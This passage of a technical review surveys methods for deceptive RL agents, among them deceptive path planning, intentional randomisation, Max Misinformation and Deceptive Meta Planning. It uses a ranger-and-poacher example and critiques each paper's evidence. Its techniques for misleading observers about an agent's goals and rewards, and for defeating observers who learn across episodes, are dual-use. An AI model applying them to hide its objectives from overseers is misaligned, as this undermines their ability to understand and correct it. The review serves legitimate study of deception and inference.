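Savas, Verginis and Topcu address a different kind of uncertainty, in which the agent knows the environment but its actions have partly random results. The agent plans its whole policy in advance against an observer who expects some inefficiency.

Savas and colleagues derive this observer from the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy here measures the randomness of the agent's actions, not the observer's uncertainty about its goal. For each goal, the observer expects the policy that minimises the expected discounted sum of

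c(s, a) − αH(π(s, ·)),

where c is the cost of an action, H is the entropy of the policy in that state, and α sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. The policy must also reach the goal with the highest possible probability. When moves have certain results, the observer considers a route exponentially less likely the more it costs, and considers routes of equal cost equally likely.

The number of routes therefore matters as well as their length. In the earlier grid with a third waterhole, M, at (0, 3), six of the ten shortest routes to A begin with a step up, as do six of the ten to B and the only shortest route to M. If the poacher expects almost perfect efficiency, a step up raises the probability he assigns to M from one third to 1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.45, whereas the Q-difference formula leaves it at one third.

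The agent's planner uses one of two cost functions, depending on the kind of deception:

ambiguity: f = Σ_G Σ_G′ |P(G) − P(G′)|

exaggeration: f = 1 + P(true goal) − max P(false goal)

The probabilities are the observer's, and both costs are 0 once the agent reaches a goal. With two waterholes and the posteriors from the Q-difference example, the ambiguity cost is 0 for a step up and 1.52 for a step left or right. The exaggeration cost is 1 for a step up, 1.76 for a step left and 0.24 for a step right. Changing the cost function thus switches the same planner from dissimulation to simulation.

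Savas and colleagues find the best policy by solving a linear program, in which the objective and every constraint are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns form an occupancy measure, x(s, a), which here is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, without discounting. The program minimises the total of g(s, a) × x(s, a), where g is the deception cost f with an optional discount for states further from the start. A stronger discount lowers this total for long deceptive routes.

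There are two constraints. The agent must leave each state as often, on average, as it enters or starts there, and it must have the highest possible chance of reaching its true goal. If a flood would stop the ranger on 5 per cent of trips whatever she did, her policy would have to succeed on the other 95 per cent. In each state, the policy chooses actions in proportion to their values of x in the solution, so if x is 3 for going up from a cell and 1 for going left, she goes up three quarters of the time.

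The resulting policy is optimal for the chosen cost, whereas DEAM's training does not guarantee an optimal policy. But the guaranteed probability of arrival is only as reliable as the model's transition probabilities.

A designer can also replace the second constraint with a deadline. In a case study using real speed data from Manhattan, the agent had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. It took a shortest route when it had 30 minutes, but headed for a decoy first when it had 40.

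### User studies of exaggerated routes

Savas and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 320 participants each saw part of one route on the 9-by-9 grid, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The routes came from four methods: the linear program, Masters and Sardina's method of visiting a decoy first, a method by Dragan and colleagues that gradually adjusts the shortest route, and the shortest route itself. For each method, one group of 20 people saw 25 per cent of the route, and three other groups of 20 saw 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

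The linear program's route produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as the gradual method. The decoy-first route also produced more wrong guesses than the shortest route and the gradual method (p < .001 for each comparison). But the degrees of freedom printed for the main test fit 240 people and three methods, not 320 people and four methods, so the report of this analysis contains an error.

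The second study had four goals and 240 participants, and its decoy-first route was also the shortest route. The linear program's route was more deceptive than the decoy-first route by every measure, but it did not differ significantly from the gradual method's route in first guesses or confidence. It did better than the gradual method only when participants also named a second most likely goal and were marked wrong if neither choice was right (p < .001).

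Each study used a single map with one route per method, so the results may not hold for other maps. Savas and colleagues tested only exaggeration and left out ambiguous routes because Dragan and colleagues had found them less deceptive. The studies therefore do not show that the ambiguity cost conceals anything from people.

### New maps and moving goals

Both DEAM and the linear program produce a policy for one particular map, so a new map or a moved goal requires new training or planning. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) used a graph neural network, which processes places and the connections between them, so the same network can work on maps of different shapes. They trained one policy for exaggeration and one for ambiguity on six small grids, then used them without retraining on larger grids and in a continuous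 forest.

The original ambiguity cost made learning difficult, probably because it gave a weak signal far from the goals. Fatemi and colleagues replaced it with a bonus based on distance. For one false goal, the bonus is 1 − d/D, where d is the difference between the agent's distances to the two goals and D is the distance between the goals. The ranger gets 1 at her starting point, where both waterholes are five moves away. After a step left, the distances are 4 and 6, and the bonus is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. She gets a bonus only on her first visit to a cell and loses all her bonuses if she misses her deadline, so she gains nothing by pacing up and down.

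These policies followed plausible deceptive routes on new maps, and the exaggeration policy made longer detours when it had more time. However, the evidence is mostly example paths. For the tests on new grids, Fatemi and colleagues chose the starts and goals by hand to show the policies at their best. They used one decoy and did not measure performance against the earlier methods. The agent sees only nearby cells, but on the grids it also receives the shortest-path distance to each goal, and calculating that distance requires a map.

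*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) presents a method that needs no training. The agent looks a few steps ahead, picks a short path at random with a preference for low cost, and then plans again. It can follow a moving decoy or avoid a newly discovered obstacle. In one simple example with little randomness, its paths closely matched the linear program's. This is promising for a method that needs so little computation, but one example cannot show how much deception it gives up on harder maps.

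| Method | Knowledge of the environment | Knowledge of rewards or goals | Model of the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity model with value iteration | Where every action leads | Every candidate reward function | The naive observer's formula |
| DEAM (Lewis and Miller) | None, but millions of practice steps | Each candidate's reward at every practice step | The naive observer's formula |
| Linear program (Savas and colleagues) | Every transition probability | Every possible goal | Prior beliefs, expected costs and α |
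| Graph network (Fatemi and colleagues) | Nearby places and distances to the goals | The true goal and a decoy | Used to train exaggeration, but not ambiguity |
| Short-range planner (Fang, Sadler and Blum) | Current position and nearby obstacles | Current positions of the true and false goals | An assumption that the observer expects efficient paths |

DEAM doesn't need a model of the environment, but this is less useful in practice than the table suggests. A ranger can't practise for millions of steps while poachers watch, so she would need a simulation of the forest to practise in. She wouldn't need to know its transition probabilities, only to try actions in it and see the results.

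All these methods also assume a fixed model of how the observer reasons. Savas and colleagues leave open how well their policies work when that model is wrong. In the experiments of *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, DEAM lost its advantage as the observer learned from one journey to the next.

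## What repeated observation reveals

The ranger goes up three cells and then left two, which keeps the poacher guessing until her last two steps. But when she arrives, he sees which waterhole she wanted, and if the rhinos are still there the next day, he can go straight to them. Chirra and colleagues raise this objection to deceptive path planning in general. An observer who has watched several complete journeys can trivially find the goal, because every journey ends there.

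Suppose the poacher has watched n walks, all of which ended at A. Laplace's simple estimate of the probability that the next walk will also end there is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 0.92 after ten walks. The ranger can still begin by going straight up the map, so that each step fits both waterholes equally well. But such steps give the poacher no reason to change his estimate, so it stays at 0.92.

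To hide her reward over many days, the ranger has to vary where she ends up, which means spending some days at places she values less. The poacher can then count how often she does each thing. With enough days, his counts will approach her occupancy measure, which Chirra and colleagues define as

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that she is in state s at time t, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the values add up to 1. Each policy has its own occupancy measure, so a patient observer eventually knows the policy. All the ranger can still hide is the reward function behind it.

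### Random actions and uncertain observers

An agent can try to hide its reward function by acting unpredictably. *AI Deception* describes maximising the entropy of the agent's policy as a common way to implement deceptive reinforcement learning. This approach is easy to confuse with the ambiguity model, which maximises the observer's uncertainty instead of the randomness of the agent's actions.

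A ranger who always climbs the ridge north of her post has a policy entropy of 0 because her actions are predictable, but the poacher who watches her climb still has 1 bit of uncertainty about where her animals are.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a ranger visits the side where her animals are on 80 per cent of days and the other side on the rest. Her policy entropy is 0.72 bits every day. After ten days, the poacher has seen her go west eight times and east twice. Each trip west multiplies the odds that the animals are in the west by four, and each trip east divides them by four, so the odds are now 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. His uncertainty about where the animals are has fallen to about 0.003 bits, although her policy is as random as it was on the first day.

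### Intentional randomisation

Intentional randomisation is a method that makes the agent's actions as random as possible while guaranteeing a minimum return. Chirra and colleagues, who credit it to a 2006 paper by Paruchuri, Tambe and others, write it as

maximise H(π) subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min

where H(π) is the policy's entropy added up over time with discounting, E_π[r] is its expected return, and E_min is the least return the user will accept. The threshold can lie anywhere between the return from choosing every action at random and the best possible return.

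Suppose a ranger visits one of three pools each day. The rhinos' pool is worth 1 to her, the deer's pool is worth 0.6, and the third pool, which is empty, is worth 0. The situation is the same every morning, so the decision process has one state and the average daily reward can replace the return. If she picks a pool at random, she averages 0.53. Her manager requires an average of at least 0.7.

To solve the problem, one adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ, which gives H(π) + λ(E_π[r] − E_min). In this example, the agent visits each pool with a probability proportional to exp(λr), where λ is just large enough to meet the threshold. A λ of about 1.09 gives probabilities of 0.50 for the rhinos, 0.33 for the deer and 0.17 for the empty pool. The average reward is 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.7. The policy entropy is 1.46 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three pools.

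A poacher who knows these probabilities can calculate the ranger's rewards from them. The natural logarithms of the probabilities, calculated before rounding, are −0.68, −1.12 and −1.77. Adding 1.77 to each gives 1.09, 0.65 and 0, and dividing by 1.09 gives the rewards, 1, 0.6 and 0.

A stricter manager would not change this. With a threshold of 0.9, λ is about 3.52 and the probabilities are 0.78, 0.19 and 0.02. The same arithmetic gives 1, 0.6 and 0.

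### The observer who expects randomness

The poacher's calculation is a simple case of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the agent maximises the sum of its reward and its policy entropy, so that it takes better actions more often but occasionally takes worse ones. The observer in Savas and colleagues' work makes the same kind of assumption. Chirra and colleagues use a version by Ziebart and colleagues, which looks for the reward function r̃ that solves

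max over r of min over ρ of { E_ρ̃[r] − E_ρ[r] − H(ρ) }.

Here ρ̃ is the occupancy measure of the observed agent and ρ is that of a rival policy. For each possible reward function, the program finds the rival with the highest total of reward and entropy, and compares that total with the reward the observed agent earned. It keeps the reward function with the smallest difference between the two. With a single state, the reward for each action is the logarithm of that action's probability, plus any constant.

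Chirra and colleagues prove that this observer defeats intentional randomisation in general. Their proof has three steps.

1. The randomised policy also maximises λr plus policy entropy, for some λ above 0. This holds because entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measure and the constraints are linear, so a weight can replace the threshold without changing the solution.
2. The observer finds a reward function r̃ for which the same policy maximises r̃ plus policy entropy.
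3. By a result that Chirra and colleagues take from Skalse and Abate, if λr and r̃ lead to the same policy in this way, r and r̃ rank all policies in the same order.

The observer therefore learns how policies rank under the agent's true reward, whatever the threshold. He does not need to know the threshold or suspect that the agent is hiding anything, because he already assumes that agents act somewhat randomly, and intentional randomisation produces exactly that sort of randomness.

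The theorem requires finite sets of states and actions and an agent that can reach every state. The observer must know the exact occupancy measure and how the environment works, including the discount factor. As printed, the theorem covers every threshold above the random policy's return, but it fails when the threshold equals the best possible return. For example, a ranger who must average a reward of 1 visits the rhinos every day, so the poacher learns her favourite pool but cannot tell whether she prefers the deer to the empty pool.

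The result holds whatever the threshold, but only for an observer who knows the exact probabilities, and this condition matters more when the threshold is low. If the manager accepts a threshold of 0.55, the ranger visits the rhinos on 34.9 per cent of days and the deer on 33.5 per cent. The exact figures would still give her away, but the poacher has only his counts. He would need nearly 15,000 days for the gap between the two pools to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 100 days at a threshold of 0.7. A low threshold therefore protects her from a poacher who has only one season to watch.

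Chirra and colleagues also give a bound for a limited number of observed episodes, but it is not much help because the number of possible policies appears in an exponent. They include every stochastic policy, so that number is infinite. Even a grid of 25 cells with four possible moves in each cell has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies. Their experiments are more informative. In three kinds of environment, an observer with only ten demonstrations recovered rewards whose best policy earned almost the maximum, even when the threshold was very low. Ten may have been enough because each demonstration contains many choices.

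### Rewards that no observer can tell apart

The poacher recovered 1, 0.6 and 0 only because he set the highest value to 1 and the lowest to 0. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0, or of 3, 2.2 and 1, would produce the same visits with a smaller λ. He does not know the ranger's threshold, so he cannot know λ or the units of her rewards.

When decisions extend over many steps, more reward functions become indistinguishable. Suppose a manager gives the ranger 2 points whenever she enters a valley and deducts 2 whenever she leaves it. With no discounting, a patrol that starts and ends outside the valley earns the same total as before. More generally, potential-based shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over an endless sequence of steps the intermediate terms cancel, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. The shaping therefore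 cannot affect which policy an agent prefers, and an observer cannot detect it from the agent's behaviour.

Chirra and colleagues therefore judge how much an observer has learned by which properties of the true reward he has recovered. In the worst case for the agent, the recovered reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. In a weaker case, the two rewards share only their best policies. A poacher who thought the pools were worth 1, 0 and 0.6 would have the ranger's favourite right but the order of the other two wrong.

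Ranking all policies correctly requires more than ranking the pools. A ranger who visits the rhinos on 70 per cent of days and the empty pool on the rest averages 0.7, which is better than visiting the deer every day. If the deer were worth 0.9, the pools would keep the same order, but this mixed policy would be worse than visiting the deer every day. In this example, anyone who knows the order of all her policies, including the random ones, knows her rewards up to scale and a constant. A poacher needs no more than that, because the scale and constant don't affect where he puts his snares.

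### Max Misinformation

Chirra and colleagues respond by turning from dissimulation to simulation. Their method, Max Misinformation, gives the agent an anti-reward, r⁻, for doing things that its true reward would not favour. The agent solves

maximise E_π[r⁻] subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min.

Suppose the ranger's anti-reward is 1 for visiting the deer and 0 for visiting the other pools. She wants to visit the deer as often as possible while keeping an average reward of at least 0.7. The empty pool earns her neither kind of reward, so she never goes there. If she visits the deer with probability p and the rhinos otherwise, her average reward is 1 − 0.4p, which is at least 0.7 when p is at most 0.75. She therefore visits the deer on three quarters of days and the rhinos on the rest. The maximum-entropy observer concludes that the deer's pool is her favourite. Her policy entropy is only 0.81 bits,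 well below that of the randomised policy that gave her away.

In larger environments, the program works as follows.

1. Find the best policy for the true reward.
2. Construct an anti-reward that makes different behaviour attractive.
3. Choose a weight λ and find the best policy for λr + r⁻.
4. Measure that policy's return by the true reward. If it is below E_min, raise λ. Otherwise, lower it.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the return is close to E_min.

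The agent can do this by trial and error, without a model of the environment. If it has a model, it can solve the problem as a linear program over occupancy measures.

These two approaches can give different results. In the ranger's case, she goes to the deer every day if λ is below 2.5, for an average of 0.6, and to the rhinos every day if it is above 2.5, for an average of 1. Adjusting λ cannot produce an average of 0.7, because the two pools tie at exactly 2.5 and only the linear program identifies the right mixture. So λ does not always determine a unique solution here, and the resulting policies are not always deterministic, contrary to what Chirra and colleagues write.

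Deterministic policies would also let an observer predict the agent's next move. Chirra and colleagues suggest preparing several Max Misinformation policies with different anti-rewards and drawing one at random before each episode. If each policy meets the return threshold, so does the mixture. A mixture of five concealed the reward about as well as a single policy. They also tried randomising individual actions, which takes less computation but can let the return fall slightly below the threshold.

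Whether the poacher can identify the ranger's favourite depends on the anti-reward. If the ranger received her anti-reward for visiting the empty pool instead of the deer, she would visit the pool on 30 per cent of days and the rhinos on 70 per cent, and the poacher would still identify her favourite.

Chirra and colleagues propose two ways to generate anti-rewards. The occupancy-based version rewards states and actions that the best policy seldom visits. The trajectory-based version sets r⁻ = −log π*(a | s), where π* is a slightly randomised version of the best policy, so actions that are less likely under π* get higher anti-rewards. In one of their examples, three outcomes with true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 have anti-rewards of 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15.

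These anti-rewards are the true rewards multiplied by −2 and shifted by a constant. An agent that maximises them earns as little true reward as the threshold allows, so all policies that earn exactly E_min are tied, including the one that intentional randomisation would produce. The same is true over many steps if π* exactly maximises reward plus entropy with the same discount factor, because −log π* then differs from a multiple of −r only by a shaping term. How well the trajectory-based version conceals a reward may therefore depend on which of the tied policies the program finds.

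### Hiding by equal visits

An agent can dissimulate over many episodes without intentional randomisation. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* defines equivocal deception, in which the agent visits a real goal and a decoy equally often so that the observer concludes that both explain its behaviour equally well. If the ranger alternates between the rhinos and the deer, she averages 0.8, which is more than she earns with intentional randomisation, and the maximum-entropy observer gives both pools the same value.

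| Method | Rhinos | Deer | Empty pool | Average reward | Policy entropy | Observer's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | Rhinos |
| Equal visits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 bit | Rhinos and deer tied |
| Intentional randomisation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.7 | 1.46 bits | Rhinos |
| Max Misinformation | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.81 bits | Deer |
| Uniformly random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.58 bits | None |

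The theorem about intentional randomisation therefore concerns maximising policy entropy, and does not show that dissimulation always fails against a patient observer. But equal visits require a fairly valuable decoy. If the ranger alternated between the rhinos and the empty pool, she would average only 0.5.

The same paper tests a method called diversionary deception, which is meant to lead the observer to a wrong conclusion, no matter which one. It adds a term to the agent's objective equal to β times the squared difference between the new occupancy measure and the honest one, so a larger β pushes the agent further from its honest behaviour. In the test, an attacker watched five computers on a network, one real and four decoys, and tried to identify the real one. He had 500 recorded runs of 500 steps each and used a neural-network version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.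 He picked the real computer in all 100 trials when β was 0.3 or less, and in none when it was 0.4. At 0.9, however, he was right 42 times, about twice as often as chance, so a larger β did not always hide the real computer better.

The system kept at least 98 per cent of its best possible reward under all three of the paper's methods. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each decoy earns only 1 per cent as much as a real computer. With four decoys, the system would still have about 96 per cent of its reward if the decoys earned nothing, so it can make them behave strangely while losing very little reward.

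### How well Max Misinformation hides a reward

Chirra and colleagues tested Max Misinformation in four kinds of environment. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, and each cell without a hole has a random value between 0 and 1. In Four Rooms, each cell's value depends on which room it is in. In the cyber security task, the agent switches between 25 configurations of a computer network, each with a value based on how many machines a simulated attacker could take over. The fourth kind is randomly generated decision processes with 28 to 40 states.

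They compared the observer's recovered reward with the true one using the correlation between the two, the return that the recovered reward's best policy would earn under the true reward, and the EPIC distance, which is designed to ignore differences of scale and shaping. The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. The table below shows the correlation and then the EPIC distance for an observer with the agent's exact occupancy measure. A lower correlation and a higher distance mean better concealment.

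| Environment | Intentional randomisation | Max Misinformation, trajectory-based |
|---|---|---|
| Random processes | 0.98 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.45 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.64 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.65 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.05 / 0.69 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.69 |
| Cyber security | 0.09 / 0.70 | 0.22 / 0.67 |

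Max Misinformation hides the reward much better than intentional randomisation in the first five rows. It does slightly worse in the cyber security task, although Chirra and colleagues write that it does better in every environment.

The middle column is also surprising. According to the theorem, an observer with the exact occupancy measure should recover the order of all policies, so the EPIC distance should be 0. The distance is close to 0 for the random processes but rises to 0.52 in the larger Four Rooms and 0.70 in the cyber security task. The program that recovered the rewards may not have found the best solution, or its assumptions may not have fit these tasks. In either case, it was a weaker observer than the one in the proof, which may also explain some of Max Misinformation's success.

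In a separate comparison, the rival was Wang and Hegde's method, which adds random noise to the Q-function during training.

| Environment | Noise in training | Max Misinformation, trajectory-based | Max Misinformation, occupancy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random processes | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.30 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.39 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.62 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.57 |

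The trajectory-based version is only slightly better than noise, and the occupancy-based version is worse in all three environments. The same version can score differently in the two comparisons. On random processes, for example, the trajectory-based version has a correlation of 0.58 in the earlier table and 0.30 here.

Chirra and colleagues' better argument against noise is that the user cannot control how much return the agent loses. In Four Rooms, the noisy agents' returns varied widely between training runs as the noise increased. With Max Misinformation, the user sets a minimum return in advance and the agent achieves it.

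### Two observers who know about the deception

An observer who knows that the agent uses Max Misinformation could try to separate its honest visits from its misleading ones. Chirra and colleagues built two such observers. Both sort the places the agent visits into clusters and recover a reward from only one cluster. One observer picks that cluster at random, and the other picks the cluster where the agent spends the most time. Both observers did worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and Chirra and colleagues conclude that their method is robust even against observers who expect deception.

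The test is too easy to support that conclusion. Max Misinformation makes the agent spend as much time as it can on misleading behaviour, so an observer who picks the most visited cluster is likely to pick a decoy. With three pools, he would choose the deer. The observer who picks at random ignores what he knows about the method. Neither observer tries to infer which true reward would have led Max Misinformation to produce the visits he saw, as someone reasoning about the agent's motives would. Each observer was also tested in only two of the four environments.

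Chirra and colleagues defend ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as a strong choice for any observer, because imitating the agent guarantees the observer at least E_min. This is a fair point, but it also exposes a weakness in their method, since any minimum return the agent secures for itself is also available to an observer who wants the same things and copies the agent. Suppose a poacher's catch at each pool is proportional to the ranger's reward there. If he trusts the reward he recovered and goes to the deer every day, he gets 0.6. If he ignores it and copies the ranger's visits, going to the rhinos one day in four, he gets 0.7.

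### Why a privacy guarantee is not enough

Wang and Hegde's noise is meant to provide differential privacy. Prakash and colleagues define this for rewards by calling two reward functions neighbours if the Euclidean distance between them is at most 1. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any neighbours r and r′ and any set S of possible results,

P(result in S | r) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S | r′) + δ.

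A smaller ε makes it harder to tell from the trained policy which of two neighbouring rewards the agent had. The guarantee also covers anything an observer computes from that policy.

But the poacher wants to know whether the rhinos are in the west or the east, and those two rewards are not neighbours. If the rhinos are worth 10, moving them from west to east changes two entries of the reward function by 10 each, a distance of 14.1. Covering that distance takes 15 steps between neighbours, and each step can multiply the ratio of probabilities by e^ε. Leaving δ aside, with ε at 1 the policy could multiply the odds of "west" over "east" by up to e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. With ε at 0.1 the limit is e^1.5, or about 4.5, so a poacher who starts by giving "west" a probability of one half could not end up above 0.82.

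That would be real protection, but it requires a lot of noise. For value iteration, Prakash and colleagues calculate that an ε of 10 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 to each update, while an ε of 0.1 requires a standard deviation of 2,080. Chirra and colleagues add that the distance between reward functions is a poor measure of what an observer learns. A reward function and its double can be far apart but rank every policy the same way, and two that are close together can both reveal the agent's favourite place.

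Prakash and colleagues trained policies with eight values of the privacy parameter ε, from 0.1 to 10, and also with no noise at all. The attacker's error was about the same in every case. They conclude that the noise failed to protect the reward, but the attack may have been so poor to begin with that noise could hardly make it worse. Some of the evidence supports their conclusion. On one map, for example, the attacker clearly located a wall of obstacles from a policy trained with noise.

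The repeated runs provide less evidence than they should. Prakash and colleagues ran each experiment ten times to account for random noise. In most cases the variance of the recovered reward for a given cell was only about 10⁻¹⁹, even though the noise had a standard deviation of 83 at one setting they describe. They also fixed the random seed, the number that determines which "random" values a program draws. If every run used the same seed, the ten runs provide no more evidence than a single run. The mismatch between the guarantee and what a poacher wants to know is therefore a stronger reason for doubt than these experiments. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, noise hid rewards fairly well, but the agent lost an unpredictable amount of reward.

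### An observer that learns from each journey

Inverse reinforcement learning usually works on a batch of recorded behaviour. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* instead studies an observer that improves between journeys while the agent adapts to it. On each journey, the observer sees the first 40 to 60 per cent of the path and assigns a probability to each of five possible goals. Afterwards, the observer learns the complete path and the true goal and adjusts its predictions, while the agent learns what probabilities the observer assigned.

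The observer is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Its only input is the agent's coordinates. Before the experiment it trains on the shortest paths of honest agents, so it starts with no training on deceptive ones. The agents travelled on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells, over 400 journeys, and the experiment was repeated 100 times.

The ambiguity model and DEAM lost their early advantage as the observer gained experience. By the last journey, it could identify the true goal early on the path. These agents plan against a formula for how an observer should interpret a path, but this observer learns which paths have led to which goals. Suppose the ranger's program always steps down before it goes up when her rhinos are at A, but goes straight up when they are at B. Both beginnings are ambiguous when measured by Q-differences, but a poacher who has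 seen each a few times can tell after one step which waterhole she is heading for.

If she went straight up in both cases and the rhinos moved between the waterholes unpredictably, this kind of learning would not help him, however many walks he watched. How often the goal changes in the experiment therefore matters, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In one passage the program chooses a new goal for every journey, while in another it chooses a start and goal at the beginning of the experiment. If the goal stayed the same for 400 journeys, the observer could ignore the path and predict the previous goal.

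The simplest countermeasure is for the agent to adjust its policy after each journey in response to the observer's latest prediction. The agent prepares for the observer it has just faced, but by the next journey the observer has learned from that path too. In the experiments, this naive agent's reward function also became easier to infer over time, and its paths stayed close to one another.

The proposed remedy, Deceptive Meta Planning, has two levels. After each journey, the agent changes its policy to increase its reward, which includes a bonus of

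(1 − P(true goal)) × 100

for arriving, where P is the probability the observer gave to the true goal. If the observer gave it 0.9, the bonus is 10, and if it gave 0.2, the bonus is 80. A further term penalises the agent when the observer's probabilities are far from equal, which amounts to rewarding the observer's entropy. The agent thus aims to keep the observer uncertain as well as to lower the probability of the true goal.

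After every two journeys, the upper level changes the policy from which the agent starts its adjustments, so that the next two adjustments will leave the agent in a better position. These changes are smaller than the lower level's, with a learning rate of 0.0001 compared with 0.001. When the upper level updated after every journey, the method did little better than the naive agent. Very long intervals between updates also made the method slightly worse, because the agent adapted too late.

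The paper explains the benefit with a theorem. The exact update for the upper level contains a term for how the agent's path will change what the observer learns, so the agent can prepare for the observer it will face next. But that term depends on second-order derivatives, which the program omits to save computation. The agent also sees only the observer's predictions, not how it learns. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental results, which may have a simpler cause. The upper level keeps moving the agent's starting policy, and the agent's paths became more varied as the experiment went on, so the observer had fewer regular patterns to learn.

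Deceptive Meta Planning kept the observer's probability for the true goal lower than any other method did throughout the 400 journeys, though its paths were slightly longer. It was less effective when a pirate could act on the observer's predictions. In a version of the pirate test that used agents and observers from three stages of the experiment, the pirate caught every type of agent more often when the observer had learned from more journeys. Agents using Deceptive Meta Planning were caught least often, and their capture rate rose most slowly.

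## Observers who expect concealment

The observer in those experiments learns which paths have led to which goals, but never considers why the agent chose them. An observer who expects concealment starts with the agent's motive. For example, a poacher would ask what route a ranger would take if she wanted to hide her goal from him, and use the answer to interpret the route she takes. If she knows he reasons this way, she can plan for it, and he can then allow for her planning.

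Researchers number the steps in this chain as levels of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. A player at level −1 ignores the other player's reasoning. A player at any higher level k assumes that the other is at level k − 1 and chooses the best response to such a player. The naive observer is at level 0, and an agent that plans against that observer's formula, as in the ambiguity model, is at level 1.

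### A buyer, a seller and two fruits

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, follow this chain up to level 3 in a small shopping game. A buyer finds an apple at one end of a corridor and an orange at the other. She walks to one of them and eats it. The seller sees her choice and knows both distances, but not how much she likes either fruit. He then sets a price for each, and she buys one. Her total is

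r(first fruit) − d(first fruit) + r(second fruit) − m(second fruit)

where r is what a fruit is worth to her, d is how far she walks for it, and m is its price. The seller receives the price she pays. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. Before he sees her choice, the seller considers every division of the values equally likely.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. The players in the paper sometimes pick the worse option by mistake, but this example assumes they never do, to keep the arithmetic simple.

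A plain buyer, at level −1, considers only the fruit in front of her. The orange gives her 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 and the apple 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so she walks to the orange. The naive seller, at level 0, concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 to her and charges just under 9 for the next one. She buys it and gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

A buyer at level 1 considers what the seller would think if she took the apple. He would conclude only that it is worth at least 1 to her. If he then charged m for an apple, buyers who valued it at more than m would buy it, and the rest would buy the orange for 10 − m. His expected income would be (10 − m)(2m − 1)/9, which is highest when the apple costs 5.25 and the orange 4.75. So she takes the apple, loses 0.5 on it, and then buys the orange for 4.75, for a net gain of 4.25.

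With these distances, every level-1 buyer should take the apple. Doing so gives her a total of at least 4.25 whatever her preferences, while starting with the orange gives her at most 2. Alon and colleagues find the same behaviour when the apple is up to about two steps away.

The suspicious seller, at level 2, knows that such a buyer takes the nearby apple whatever her tastes. He therefore learns nothing from her choice and charges 5 for each fruit. A level 3 buyer who expects this seller still does best by taking the apple, because the seller would treat a walk of nine steps as proof that she loves oranges.

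| Buyer's level | Seller's level | Fruit she takes first | Price of the orange | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | Orange | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Apple | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 2 | Apple | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | Apple | 5 | 4 |

The seller's suspicion earns him only 0.25 here. It keeps him from drawing a false conclusion, but he still can't work out what the buyer wants. Suspicion is more useful when the buyer's choice requires extra effort. If she walks further for an apple than she would have for an orange, the level-2 seller takes this as strong evidence that she likes apples, because a level-1 buyer in that position would tend to pretend to like oranges.

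The buyer can also manipulate the seller more subtly. When the apple is 7 steps away, a plain buyer prefers it if she values it at more than 7, but a level-1 buyer goes for it only if she values it at more than about 7.5. A level-1 buyer who values it at 7.3 therefore takes the orange first, and the naive seller then offers her the apple at a discount.

### How much the choice gives away

Alon and colleagues measure the buyer's concealment by the mutual information between her preferences and her first choice, which is how much, on average, seeing the choice reduces uncertainty about her preferences. If buyers make no mistakes, this equals the entropy of the choice. With the apple 1 step away, a plain buyer takes the orange in one case out of ten, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits. With both fruits 5 steps away, it is 1 bit. For the level-1 buyer with the nearby apple, it is 0, because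 she makes the same choice whatever her preferences are.

In the experiments, too, the plain buyer's choice reveals most when the fruits are about equally far away. The level-1 buyer reveals much less, especially when one fruit is close. The level-3 buyer reveals slightly less still at some distances, but she has little room to improve. Her mutual information moves in the opposite direction to the level-1 buyer's in two ranges, falling when the apple is between 3 and 3.5 steps away and rising when it is between 4 and 5. Alon and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hide more where the level-1 strategy reveals more.

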